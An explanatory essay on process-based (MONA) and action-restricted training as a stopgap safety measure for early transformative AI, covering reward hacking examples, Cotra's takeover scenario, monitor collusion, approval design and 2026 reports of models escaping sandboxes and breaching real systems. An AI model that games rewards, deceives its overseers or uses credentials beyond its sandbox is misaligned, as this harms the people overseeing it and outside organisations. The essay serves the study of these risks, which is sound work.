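# Process-based and action-restricted training as a stopgap for early transformative AI

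## What the approach is and what a stopgap is meant to achieve

In process-based training, an overseer judges each step an AI system proposes, and that judgment is the only source of reward, so how the step turns out doesn't affect the training. Action-restricted training limits what the system can do while it thinks and acts. For instance, it may be able to write a plan for people to follow but have no internet access. Both belong to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

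Some advocates regard these methods as a lasting foundation for safe AI. The more modest case for them is as a stopgap that only has to work for early transformative AI, meaning the first systems able to drastically speed up research or the economy, at or somewhat above the level of human experts. If the restrictions made these systems safe enough to use, developers could have them work on alignment. The results of that work would then have to replace the restrictions once AI became too capable for them to keep it safe.

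### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the system slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When a task takes a long series of actions, training usually pushes the system towards the action that leads to the largest expected sum of present and future reward. A chess program can learn this way to give up a knight for a checkmate ten moves later, without anyone having to explain the sacrifice or even understand it.

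That freedom is a problem when the reward measures the wrong thing. Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to lower the heating bill, and the assistant's reward depends on the spring bill. It may learn to seal the windows and find a cheaper tariff, but it may also learn to alter the smart meter to read low. If the family never finds out, the lower bill earns the reward, and training reinforces the tampering along with the assistant's other actions.

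Researchers call this reward hacking. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define it as achieving a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Tampering with the meter is multi-step because it earns a high reward only through the later false reading.

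Training that rewards a low spring bill is outcome-based. In process-based training, the family would instead read each proposal and mark it on the spot. "Get quotes from three insulation firms" would earn a good mark, whatever the spring bill turned out to be. "Recalibrate the meter" would earn a bad mark from anyone who saw through it and perhaps a lukewarm one from anyone who didn't, but the false reading months later would not raise either mark. Training would therefore stop favouring the tampering even if the family never caught it. The drawback is that if some odd boiler setting would save a third of the gas for reasons nobody in the house could follow, outcome-based training might find it, but process-based training probably would not.

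The assistant can still gain from a proposal that seems better than it is, but it is no longer rewarded for changing things in the world without the family's knowledge.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, described a precursor of the method in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". Most work on AI safety at the time was about how to give the right goals to machines that pursue goals. Christiano instead imagined an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two could make, because an action has to look good to both. But Christiano expected Arthur's errors to be milder than those of a machine that pursues goals.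 If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a slack assistant, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who would correct it. Christiano hoped to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and scale up both in parallel, and he did not present the approach as a temporary measure.

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and gave most of the credit for its ideas to Christiano and the researcher Jon Uesato. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they build it from subtasks that people can understand, and supervise the reasoning in each. Their example of trust in process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected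 to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, although they had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by. Part of the argument is practical, since nobody can wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast, and alignment research has the same difficulty. Like Christiano, Stuhlmüller and Byun had a lasting design in mind, and they left open whether it or the outcome-based approach would come to dominate.

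The stopgap version comes mostly from Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an AI trained only on tasks of the form "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans", never "accomplish X". People reward a plan for making sense to them, whether or not it later works.

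Karnofsky's version resembles the Ought proposal so closely that even specialists can confuse them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes needed a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky to find the difference, which he explains in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). As Byrnes reads them, Stuhlmüller and Byun rely on limiting how much opaque computation happens between visible steps. Karnofsky's version has no such limit. An AI could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose sending an email, provided that it had no internet access or human contact during those hours and that any reward depended only on a judgment of the proposal, not on the email's effects. The method therefore requires confining the AI while it thinks, which is why the case for a stopgap combines process-based and action-restricted training.

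Byrnes also explains that this version aims only to prevent a gradual failure. In that failure, an AI happens to grab a bit of money, access or influence, nobody notices, the grab improves its results, and training reinforces the behavior until the system does such things boldly and well. This version doesn't address an AI that behaves perfectly throughout training and turns on its developers later. He notes that the idea is now also called MONA, after the formal version from Farquhar and colleagues.

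### Process supervision is something else

Machine-learning researchers use a similar phrase, "process supervision", for a technique with a different purpose. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two automatic graders of mathematical solutions, one trained on feedback about final answers and the other on feedback about every line of reasoning. Each grader picked the solution it rated highest from many candidates. The line-by-line grader picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. OpenAI used the term "alignment tax" for the performance developers give up by using a safer method, and reported that the tax was negative in mathematics, meaning the safer method also worked better.

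That result does not carry over to process-based training. Process supervision determines what gets marked, but not how far the credit for a later mark extends back to earlier steps. Suppose the family with the heating bill marks every step out of ten. Sealing the windows earns 7, and the assistant's next monthly report, which shows a modest saving, earns 6. Recalibrating the meter puzzles the family and earns 5, but the next report shows a large saving and earns 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these marks credits the first step with the total, so it favours recalibrating the meter, by 15 to 13. Process-based training adjusts the first step using only that step's mark, so it favours sealing the windows, by 7 to 5.

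Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Their models, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and a reward at every step, still learned multi-step reward hacks, such as writing tests for their own code that a trivial program could pass. Steps are also unusually easy to check in mathematics, because a reader can check a line of algebra without testing it in the world. OpenAI said it did not know how broadly its finding would generalise.

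### Magma's predicament

Karnofsky's reasons for wanting limited systems come from a scenario by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single powerful model on a wide range of tasks, from software engineering to forecasting, rewarding it based on human feedback and other measures of performance. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks deceiving them earns more reward than honesty. A model that understands its own training will learn to look safe at all times and to exploit those mistakes where it can. Later, many copies of the model run research that people can barely follow, and human control weakens. Seizing control then becomes the model's best way to secure reward, and to achieve most other goals it might have. To see the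 danger clearly, Cotra assumes that companies race ahead and take only obvious precautions, but she does not predict that they will.

Karnofsky asks what Magma could do if it took the danger seriously. In his version, the company has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It also has between six months and two years to set up special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Magma faces two risks. If it deploys its AI and the training has gone wrong, it may cause the catastrophe itself, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If it holds back, a less careful company or government may deploy something worse, which he calls inaction risk.

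Magma then can't avoid the danger by abstaining, and its best move is to build AI that is safe enough to use and strong enough to reduce the danger from everyone else. Such systems could find and patch the security holes that a hostile AI would exploit. They could do alignment research, which Magma might share with its competitors. They could also produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, or design ways for rival developers to monitor one another without revealing trade secrets. Magma's safe systems, together with the people around them, need to stay at least as powerful as the unsafe ones that others release, so the standard they have to meet keeps changing.

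"Limited AI systems" are one tool for this job, and Karnofsky gives three examples. A system might lack situational awareness, meaning that it knows little about being an AI in training, and work only on narrow technical problems. It might be myopic, caring only about an immediate result. Or its training might be process-based. Each removes something that Cotra's model needs to take over. Without situational awareness, a system cannot tailor its behavior to its judges. A myopic system has no motive to behave well for months while it waits for an opening. Process-based training never rewards a result achieved by hidden means, which leaves only the much simpler task of a person reading a plan and approving it.

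Limited systems could also monitor other AIs. One of Karnofsky's worries about using AIs to check each other is collusion. A monitor might stay silent about a dangerous plan because it expects the AIs behind the plan to reward it if they succeed. A monitor with a short enough time horizon has little reason to stay silent for a later reward.

He says it "doesn't seem super likely" that limited systems would be enough to meet Magma's goals, though if they were, he thinks the outlook would be good almost regardless of what else happened. He lists them alongside tools for reading a model's internal state and AIs that audit one another.

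### What has to be true

The case for the stopgap rests on four premises:

1. The restrictions lower the risk from early transformative AI.
2. Systems under those restrictions can still do valuable work.
3. The work pays off before the restrictions fail.
4. Developers in competition with one another will accept the cost.

Smaller steps and tighter confinement make it easier to believe that the risk is lower, but they also make the AI systems less useful, and that loss harder to accept.

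Byrnes grants that the method solves the narrow problem of reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power. He and Karnofsky disagree about goal misgeneralization, where an AI learns a goal that fits its training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. Karnofsky thinks goal misgeneralization is noticeably less likely to end in disaster than rewarding an AI for unintended results, while Byrnes considers it a massive problem that the method does not solve.

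Karnofsky and Byrnes also disagree about how useful the approach would be. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Karnofsky raises the possibility that limited systems could do "huge amounts" of alignment research that would apply to their less limited successors. Byrnes suspects that the alignment tax is "potentially infinite", meaning that a powerful AI under these rules might be unable to do anything significant. He bases this on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and says his judgment may not apply to language models.

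The time available could be short. Karnofsky accepts in *Success without dignity* (2023) that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. He adds that AI systems could do a lot in those months, and that safety research would not have to keep up with capabilities for long if it produced a decisive demonstration of danger or an alignment method that scales. The restrictions might also stop working without anyone noticing. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes systems that go from being honest and helpful to only appearing so while they prepare to take over.

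As for competition, Karnofsky guesses in the same essay that AI without limits will eventually be more powerful, so much depends on whether developers stay with limited AI until they can make the other kind safe. An AI that can do alignment research could probably also help build a stronger AI, and its owner decides which it works on. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra discussed AI companies' stated plan to redirect their AI labour towards alignment and security when the critical period comes. None of the companies had committed to redirecting a specific amount.

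## How training on approval instead of results works

Whether the restrictions lower the risk depends first on what the training rewards. In his collected forum comments, *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky summarizes the procedure as a cycle. The AI thinks about its next step for up to some maximum time, takes it, and begins again. Most steps go ahead without affecting training. Occasionally, at random, the developers stop the AI before it acts, have it generate several alternative next steps, and question it closely about its reasoning. They then adjust the model based on which alternative they like best, without knowing how any of them would turn out.

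Byrnes uses the example of a firm that wants a cheaper lidar unit, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. Suppose the AI thinks for an hour and then proposes an email asking a supplier what determines the price of its lasers. If auditors check this step, they compare the email with other things the AI could have done and rate how sensible each looks. Nobody sends anything until they finish. The training update then makes the AI more likely to produce the preferred proposal and the kind of thinking that led to it. If auditors checked, say, one step in fifty, a project of 500 steps would supply about ten training signals.

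A proposal can be a suggestion for people to carry out or a command that a simple program executes at once. Commands let the AI work on its own between audits, although it must stay confined while it thinks. Karnofsky corrected Byrnes on this point in their exchange. An AI trained this way to make money ethically could take real steps towards making it, rather than only writing a plan.

### Where the training signal stops

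In the last part of Byrnes's reconstruction, each update applies only to what the AI did since the previous step ended. Training treats everything earlier as given, as though someone else had done it. In a neural network that learns by passing error signals backwards through time, the developers would use a stop-gradient to cut the signal at the step boundary.

Without the cut, later ratings would reward earlier misbehaviour, as they did with the heating bill. Suppose the AI poses as a large customer in an unaudited email to a supplier, who replies with confidential cost figures. The auditors then give a high rating to a design that uses the figures. If that rating also counted towards the email, training would reinforce the deception, even though the auditors had rated the design correctly.

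The cut-off doesn't help if the score reflects results. An overseer who waits to see what the email brings in before rating it is still rewarding the system for consequences. The method therefore needs both the right source of reward and the right cut-off. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues isolate the effect of the cut-off by giving both versions of each system the same feedback and changing only how far back it reaches.

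The cut only controls which behaviour gets the credit. The same network takes every step, so what it learns from an audit of the design can still change how it writes the email next time.

Byrnes compares the AI this training aims to produce to an employee who sincerely believes, while writing an email, that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then meet him at the gates of heaven to judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. When the world doesn't end, he believes the same about the next email. He would care how the recipient might respond only to the extent that his boss could foresee it. Ordinary employees don't think this way, even if they care little about the company, because they know they will have to face their boss again next week.

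### The two objectives

Farquhar and colleagues write the difference as two formulas. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. In slightly simplified notation, the policy should choose

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a} \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[ \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \big] \Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a$ is any action the agent could take, and $a_i is the one the policy should choose. The reward for an action is $r(s_i, a)$, and the sum in square brackets adds up the rewards at every later step, from $r_{i+1}$ to the last one, $r_T$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen next, which depends on the policy's later choices and on how the world responds. The arg max picks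 the action that makes the whole expression largest.

The MONA objective is shorter:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a} \big( r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a) \big)$$

The objective no longer sums over later steps. The instantaneous reward, $r^I$, is what the task gives immediately for this action. The non-myopic approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because it considers a single step, even though the overseer looks ahead when estimating approval.

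Without $r^A$, the formula would describe an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward, as if $\gamma$ were zero, which would be little use on a long task. David Lindner, who worked on MONA at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that $r^I$ will often be zero for intermediate steps, since they haven't achieved anything yet. When it isn't zero, it can reflect a real result, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, if that result arrives within the step. This makes MONA a little less strict than Karnofsky's loop, where a step's results don't count at all.

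Both formulas can produce an AI that works towards distant ends, but its foresight comes from different places. The chess program that gives up a knight gets its foresight through optimization, which credits the sacrifice for later wins. Under MONA, the sacrifice gets no credit for later wins, so the program will learn it only if a coach sees that it leads to checkmate and gives it a higher reward. The foresight then comes through the reward. The coach doesn't need to have thought of the move herself, as long as she understands why it works.

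How well such a program plays therefore depends on the coach, and Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy could expect after the action, MONA finds a policy that is also optimal by the ordinary standard. If the approval instead equals the future reward an expert could expect by taking over after the action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert, because at every move it picks the best action for the expert to continue from. So a coach who bases her approval on how well she could continue the game herself could still train a player better than she is.

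Filan observes that if the approval is an exact forecast of a faulty reward, MONA amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning and no longer prevents any of the hacks that the faulty reward reinforces.

Developers can also choose an intermediate horizon by taking the sum over the next few steps and adding the approval at the end. A longer horizon generally makes the system more capable and leaves more room for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this doesn't always hold. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that optimizes over one step scores 91 points, while an agent that optimizes over two scores minus 91.

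### Which parts of the future the agent has reason to control

The safety argument for MONA is about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. To find these incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each state or reward to whatever it affects. The agent has an incentive to control anything that lies on a chain of arrows from its action to a reward that counts for that action.

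Their Theorem 3.1 applies this test to both kinds of agent at the moment they choose an action. The ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and every reward from the current one until the end of the task. The MONA agent has an incentive to control the next state and the two parts of its current reward, $r^I$ and $r^A$, but no state or reward after those.

The proof follows the arrows from an action to the rewards it affects. An action changes the next state, which changes the one after it, and so on to the end, and each state affects a reward. Ordinary training counts all of those rewards, so every state in the chain affects the agent's score. MONA counts only the first reward, so the later states no longer affect the score, even though the action still changes them. In the heating bill example, the spring meter reading is a later state, so an assistant trained with MONA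 gains nothing by falsifying it.

The agent still has an important incentive to influence $r^A$ itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well when it won't. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a system may end up with goals that its training never rewarded.

It also depends on the diagram having no arrow from a later state to the current approval, a condition that developers have to create in practice. If the overseer's score for an action depended on a later state, the action could affect the score through that state, and the incentive to control that state would return.

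### A two-step example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI writes tests for a program and then writes a program meant to pass them. An overseer scores the tests as soon as they are written, and the program later earns a score equal to the share of tests it passes. If the AI writes honest tests that cover the awkward cases, its program passes half of them. If it writes tests that are correct but too easy, a trivial program passes them all. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

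| Tests | Score now | Score later | Total, used by ordinary training | Score now, used by MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Too easy | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

Ordinary training scores the easy tests higher than the honest ones, 1.85 to 1.4, while MONA scores the honest tests slightly higher, 0.9 to 0.85. MONA trains the second step separately, so the AI still learns to write programs that pass as many of the honest tests as possible.

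Under MONA, the overseer only has to rate the easy tests slightly lower than the honest ones, and she can do that without catching the trick. Ordinary training would favour the honest tests only if she scored the easy ones below 0.4, which means recognising that something is badly wrong with them. The disadvantage is that a developer who looks only at total reward will see 1.4 for MONA and 1.85 for ordinary training, and may well conclude that MONA has produced the worse system.

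Suppose the overseer gives the easy tests 0.95, perhaps because they look tidy. Since 0.95 is higher than 0.9, MONA favours the easy tests too. Training still gives them no credit for the effortless pass that follows, but the overseer's mistake has the same effect as if it did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble into a multi-step hack this way, when the set-up happens to score well on its own. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because a long scheme that looks good but ends badly is hard to find by accident.

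Filan pressed Lindner on the case in which both kinds of test score the same. MONA then favours neither kind, and the result depends on what the model already tends to write. Filan doubted that this would favour honest tests, since easy ones are the shortest to write. Lindner replied that he did not expect exact ties in practice, because a person with a rough sense of the task would find trivial tests a bit odd and mark them down. He thought the AI grader in his team's experiments had probably done the same, although its instructions mentioned only whether the tests were valid and correct. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so his explanation remains a guess.

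### What may count as approval

Approval must not depend on observing what an action led to. Farquhar and colleagues otherwise let the overseer be a person who gives scores, a model trained to predict such scores, a formula written by hand, or an AI critic that looks for signs of good reasoning. The AI in training can explain why its step is a good idea before the overseer scores it, though this also gives it more opportunity to sway the overseer. Judging can be slow because training can take place offline. A team could carry out a whole research project on whether one proposed step was wise, even if that would take too long once the AI was deployed.

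The rule excludes both observed results and scores derived from them. For example, one shortcut in mathematical training is to have a model finish a problem many times from a given line and score that line by how often the final answer is right. This resembles process-based feedback because every step gets a score, but each score measures outcomes.

Predicted results are harder to classify, since an overseer can hardly judge whether a step will be useful without some thought about what it will lead to. Consider a task from the MONA experiments. An AI first summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision, so a summary that smuggles it in pays off at the second step. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways for an overseer to score the summary, roughly from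 the safest to the least safe:

1. She asks whether the summary would help her to finish the task in her own way. A code that she can't read would not.
2. She estimates how useful the summary is if the AI carries on from there, without seeing what the AI then does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one.
3. She hands the estimate to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect the high score it will bring and bid accordingly, without telling her why. She would then reward the hack on their word.
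4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality, and scores the summary by how well she did. The AI can now gain by nudging her towards a decision without her noticing.
5. She has the AI finish the task in a simulation and scores the result. The only protection left is that the AI cannot learn to exploit anything the simulation leaves out.
6. She lets the real task run to its end and calculates the score from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

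The AI had a similar opportunity when a frozen model finished the task in place of the overseer, and in the loan experiments the hacking returned. Approval can also be uninformative even when results are kept out of it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced exact approval with a learned version in a small grid puzzle and saw no reward hacking but little useful behaviour, though the training runs were very short.

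Filan worries about an overseer who foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but doesn't see how the AI will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't rate the step higher because of it, and one who also sees the underhand method will rate the step lower. Filan's example is an AI that sets up another optimizer, perhaps a company with a profit target. The overseer can be confident that the company will make the profit without knowing how. Lindner thought overseers would seldom be in this position, but he said the key problem in designing the approval signal is that future rewards can leak into it, and that his team had no general solution.

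### How it compares with training on human ratings

Developers already train chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters score or compare replies, and training makes replies like the better-rated ones more likely. Lindner told Filan that this is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize for a single response. Training this way doesn't reward a chatbot for steering a user towards a later question that it can answer impressively. MONA doesn't prevent flattery, however, because flattery is rewarded within a single reply.

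Both methods can use human ratings, but they differ when an AI works for hours on a task. Developers training on results could let an agent act for a day and then rate the final result. Lindner would have it act for perhaps an hour and then ask whether it has a good approach to the problem. The rater would then have to estimate how useful unfinished work will be, rather than assess finished work.

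Ordinary raters are also free to consider consequences. A user who runs a chatbot's code before rating it is rating an outcome. Some researchers propose going further by showing raters a simulation of what would follow from an answer, so that they are less likely to favor flattering but useless advice. Farquhar and colleagues would keep consequences out of the rating and address flattery by other means, such as giving overseers better tools for judging each answer. They would accept some single-step hacks to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, because they think people can usually detect and prevent single-step hacks more easily. This holds only if developers keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

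## How limits on the AI's actions work

Judging a step is only useful if the AI has done nothing besides propose it. An AI that could browse the web or write to people while it thought would already be acting on the world, and an overseer who read only the final proposal would miss most of what it did. The training rule therefore needs limits on what the AI can do between judgments.

Suppose a company asks an AI research assistant whether a small language model loses some of its safety training when developers train it further on legal documents. To find out, the assistant has to run experiments on the company's computing cluster, a large group of machines that many teams share.

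### What each limit prevents

The basic limit is a ban on outside contact while the AI thinks, though Byrnes would let it search a saved copy of the web. The research assistant could read downloaded papers and make notes for hours, but it couldn't log in to the cluster. Training updates cover only this period, when the AI has no chance to grab money or access, so they can't reinforce doing so.

Something outside the workspace has to carry out the proposal. If people do it, they can refuse, ask questions or notice a mistake halfway through. How much this protects against harm depends on whether they understand what they are doing. Karnofsky imagines asking an AI for a much cheaper solar panel. It might give unreadable code and detailed instructions for factory workers, with no justification except its record of being right. Or it might explain the engineering so well that a team could build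 the panel without further help. In the first case the workers add little safety, because they would follow a harmful instruction as readily as a useful one.

A simple script can check commands faster, and it can't be persuaded to approve one. Developers can have it refuse any command that isn't on an approved list. But a short command can start a long program, so if the assistant proposes "run train.py", the overseer has to read train.py as well.

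Developers can also give the AI only narrow tasks. For software that manages the workload of a data centre, Farquhar and colleagues describe a "safe envelope", a range of permitted settings within which the system can choose freely. They think this works where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach a given result. A general-purpose assistant on a shared cluster can act in far too many ways for anyone to list the dangerous ones.

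Giving a model a narrow task doesn't guarantee that it will stay within that task, either. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had deliberately left internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes this and similar incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

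The last limit, keeping the AI ignorant of its own situation, is probably the hardest to impose. Byrnes expects a capable system to work out that auditors will judge its proposals, because thinking through their reactions leads to higher scores. Current models already know a lot about how developers test them. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, four recent Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of the scenarios in one safety evaluation, compared with 29% and 36% for two older models. A system that only designs circuits might not need such knowledge, but the research assistant does, because its job is to study how companies train and test language models.

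Byrnes mentions a cap on hidden computation as a possible addition to these limits, and Christiano's preference for smaller models would have a similar effect.

### Limits in training and limits in use

The same limit has different effects depending on when it applies. In training, it determines what behaviour the updates can reinforce. Suppose the assistant could read the shared cluster's files while it was thinking, and came across another team's unpublished results. Its next proposal would be better informed, the overseer would rate it highly without knowing why it was better, and training would reinforce the snooping. Only keeping the files out of reach prevents this, because an overseer who approves proposals in advance still doesn't see how the assistant arrived at them.

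After training, the limit determines how much damage a bad action can do. A cap on machine time stops a runaway experiment after a few hours, and an account without permission to delete files can't be used to erase anyone's data, whatever goals the assistant learned in training.

Developers can limit the assistant's actions during training without limiting them afterwards, or the reverse. If they train it in a closed workspace and then give it access to the whole cluster, they have never rewarded it for reading other teams' files, but nothing stops it from doing so. If they train it with open access and confine it afterwards, the confinement has to withstand habits it may have learned in training. Karnofsky advises Magma, his fictional company, to close security holes because this both reduces the harm from a misaligned system and gives training fewer chances to make the system worse.

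Auditing one step in fifty can be enough to train the AI, but in use the other forty-nine go ahead unchecked. To prevent serious harm, a person or a fixed rule has to check every step that could cause it.

The training method also affects how long a limit stays effective. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit and discovers ransomware. At first, a scanner on outgoing code catches it. But an attack that got past the scanner would be profitable, so ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to disguise the code. With MONA, disguising the code earns no extra reward because it doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer has never thought about disguised code.

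### How large a step should be

Farquhar and colleagues count a step as finished when the AI receives a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website, but developers can choose larger or smaller ones. For an AI research assistant, a step could be a single command, a single experiment or the whole project.

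| Step size | What the assistant proposes | What the overseer checks | What the script executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | Copy the legal documents to a working folder | The command, and the commands before it | That command only |
| One experiment | A 200-line program, a time limit and a note on what each result would mean | Every line, the data it reads and the folder it writes to | The whole program, up to the time limit |
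| The whole project | A 12,000-line program that runs thirty experiments, choosing each one in light of the last | A summary, the overall budget and samples of the code | Everything, for a week, with no further approval |

When the overseer approves each command separately, the assistant can do little harm at a time, and mistakes are usually easy to fix. If the overseer carelessly approves copying the wrong folder, the assistant can propose the right one next. But if each of the project's thirty experiments takes sixty commands, the overseer has to give 1,800 approvals. At a minute each, that is thirty hours of dull work, and people don't stay attentive for that long. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) mentions that Anthropic recognises this problem in its own products, where constant requests for permission lead users to pay less attention to what they approve.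 It can also be hard to see what a single command is for. For example, copying a folder looks harmless, but a later command might send the copy somewhere.

When each step is a whole experiment, the overseer sees its purpose and means together. If she needs forty minutes to read each program, reading all thirty takes twenty hours, less than the single commands did. But the assistant has more room to mislead her, for instance by choosing a safety test that the retrained model will pass easily. Approval-based training doesn't prevent this kind of single-step reward hacking, so she has to know the subject well enough to spot a weak test.

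The whole project is the most useful thing to hand over and the hardest to judge. At the same reading speed, its 12,000 lines take forty hours. Reading them isn't enough, because if the program chooses between two options after each of the first 29 experiments, it can follow more than 500 million paths. The overseer approves all of them at once, including any in which the program omits an inconvenient result without reporting it. The assistant has put a whole series of steps into one, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that this kind of branching is what makes a series harder to evaluate than a single step of the same length.

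Farquhar and colleagues advise system designers to shrink the step to "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately", which in this example is probably one experiment. They add that a step should be safely smaller than the AI would need to do unacceptable harm in one go. This second limit may allow long steps for a weak system, but they say it could be very low for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how low. A stopgap only needs to work for systems in between, although an expert who can vouch for 200 lines written by today's assistant may not be able to vouch for 200 lines written by its successor.

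Steps can also be too small to be worth judging. When asked how the method would apply to an AI that operates a computer, Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, said that if each action were a single click, he would let a step contain perhaps a hundred of them. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate effect of an action before she scores it, which he thought was safe and would prevent many silly errors. If the assistant's copy command fails because the folder doesn't exist, the overseer can give it a lower score without having to predict the failure.

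Letting the overseer see a step's immediate effect before she scores it relaxes Karnofsky's version, in which she judges the step before anyone carries it out. This works only for small steps. The immediate effect of a command is an error message or a copied folder, but that of the week-long program is the outcome of the project, and scoring that would be outcome-based training. The script's restrictions have to prevent any damage, because the overseer scores a command only after it has run.

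### Whether a sealed workspace stays sealed

Byrnes considers whether the gradual failure he describes could begin with an AI getting out of its workspace "a little bit", without particularly intending to, and scoring better as a result. In 2023 he called this far-fetched, or at least easy to solve with ordinary security work. He granted that confining an AI that is trying to escape is probably very hard, but he treated that as a separate problem.

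Evidence from 2026 makes the accidental version look less far-fetched. Anthropic tests its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

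Models look outside their sandbox much more often than they use what they find there. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios built to tempt them. In a typical case of misuse that Clubic describes, the model found a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command after concluding that its task allowed this. Much like the AI in Byrnes's scenario, such a model is trying to finish a routine job, not to escape.

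The improvement since Mythos 5 suggests that training can discourage models from using outside resources as well as teach them to do it. Clubic reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside resources less and less during reinforcement learning, though the researchers can't fully explain why. They also don't know how much of the newer models' improvement comes from treating the scenarios as possible tests. Clear instructions also help. When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules, the newest models left it in at most about 2% of scenarios, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

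Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four real breaches, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as serious. Better set-up would have prevented all four breaches, which gives some support to Byrnes's faith in ordinary security. The findings are less informative about minor lapses, which are how his scenario begins, and Anthropic's first, smaller scan had missed one of the four incidents.

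Even correctly configured limits may not contain the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In December the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's two newest models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. However, Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended.

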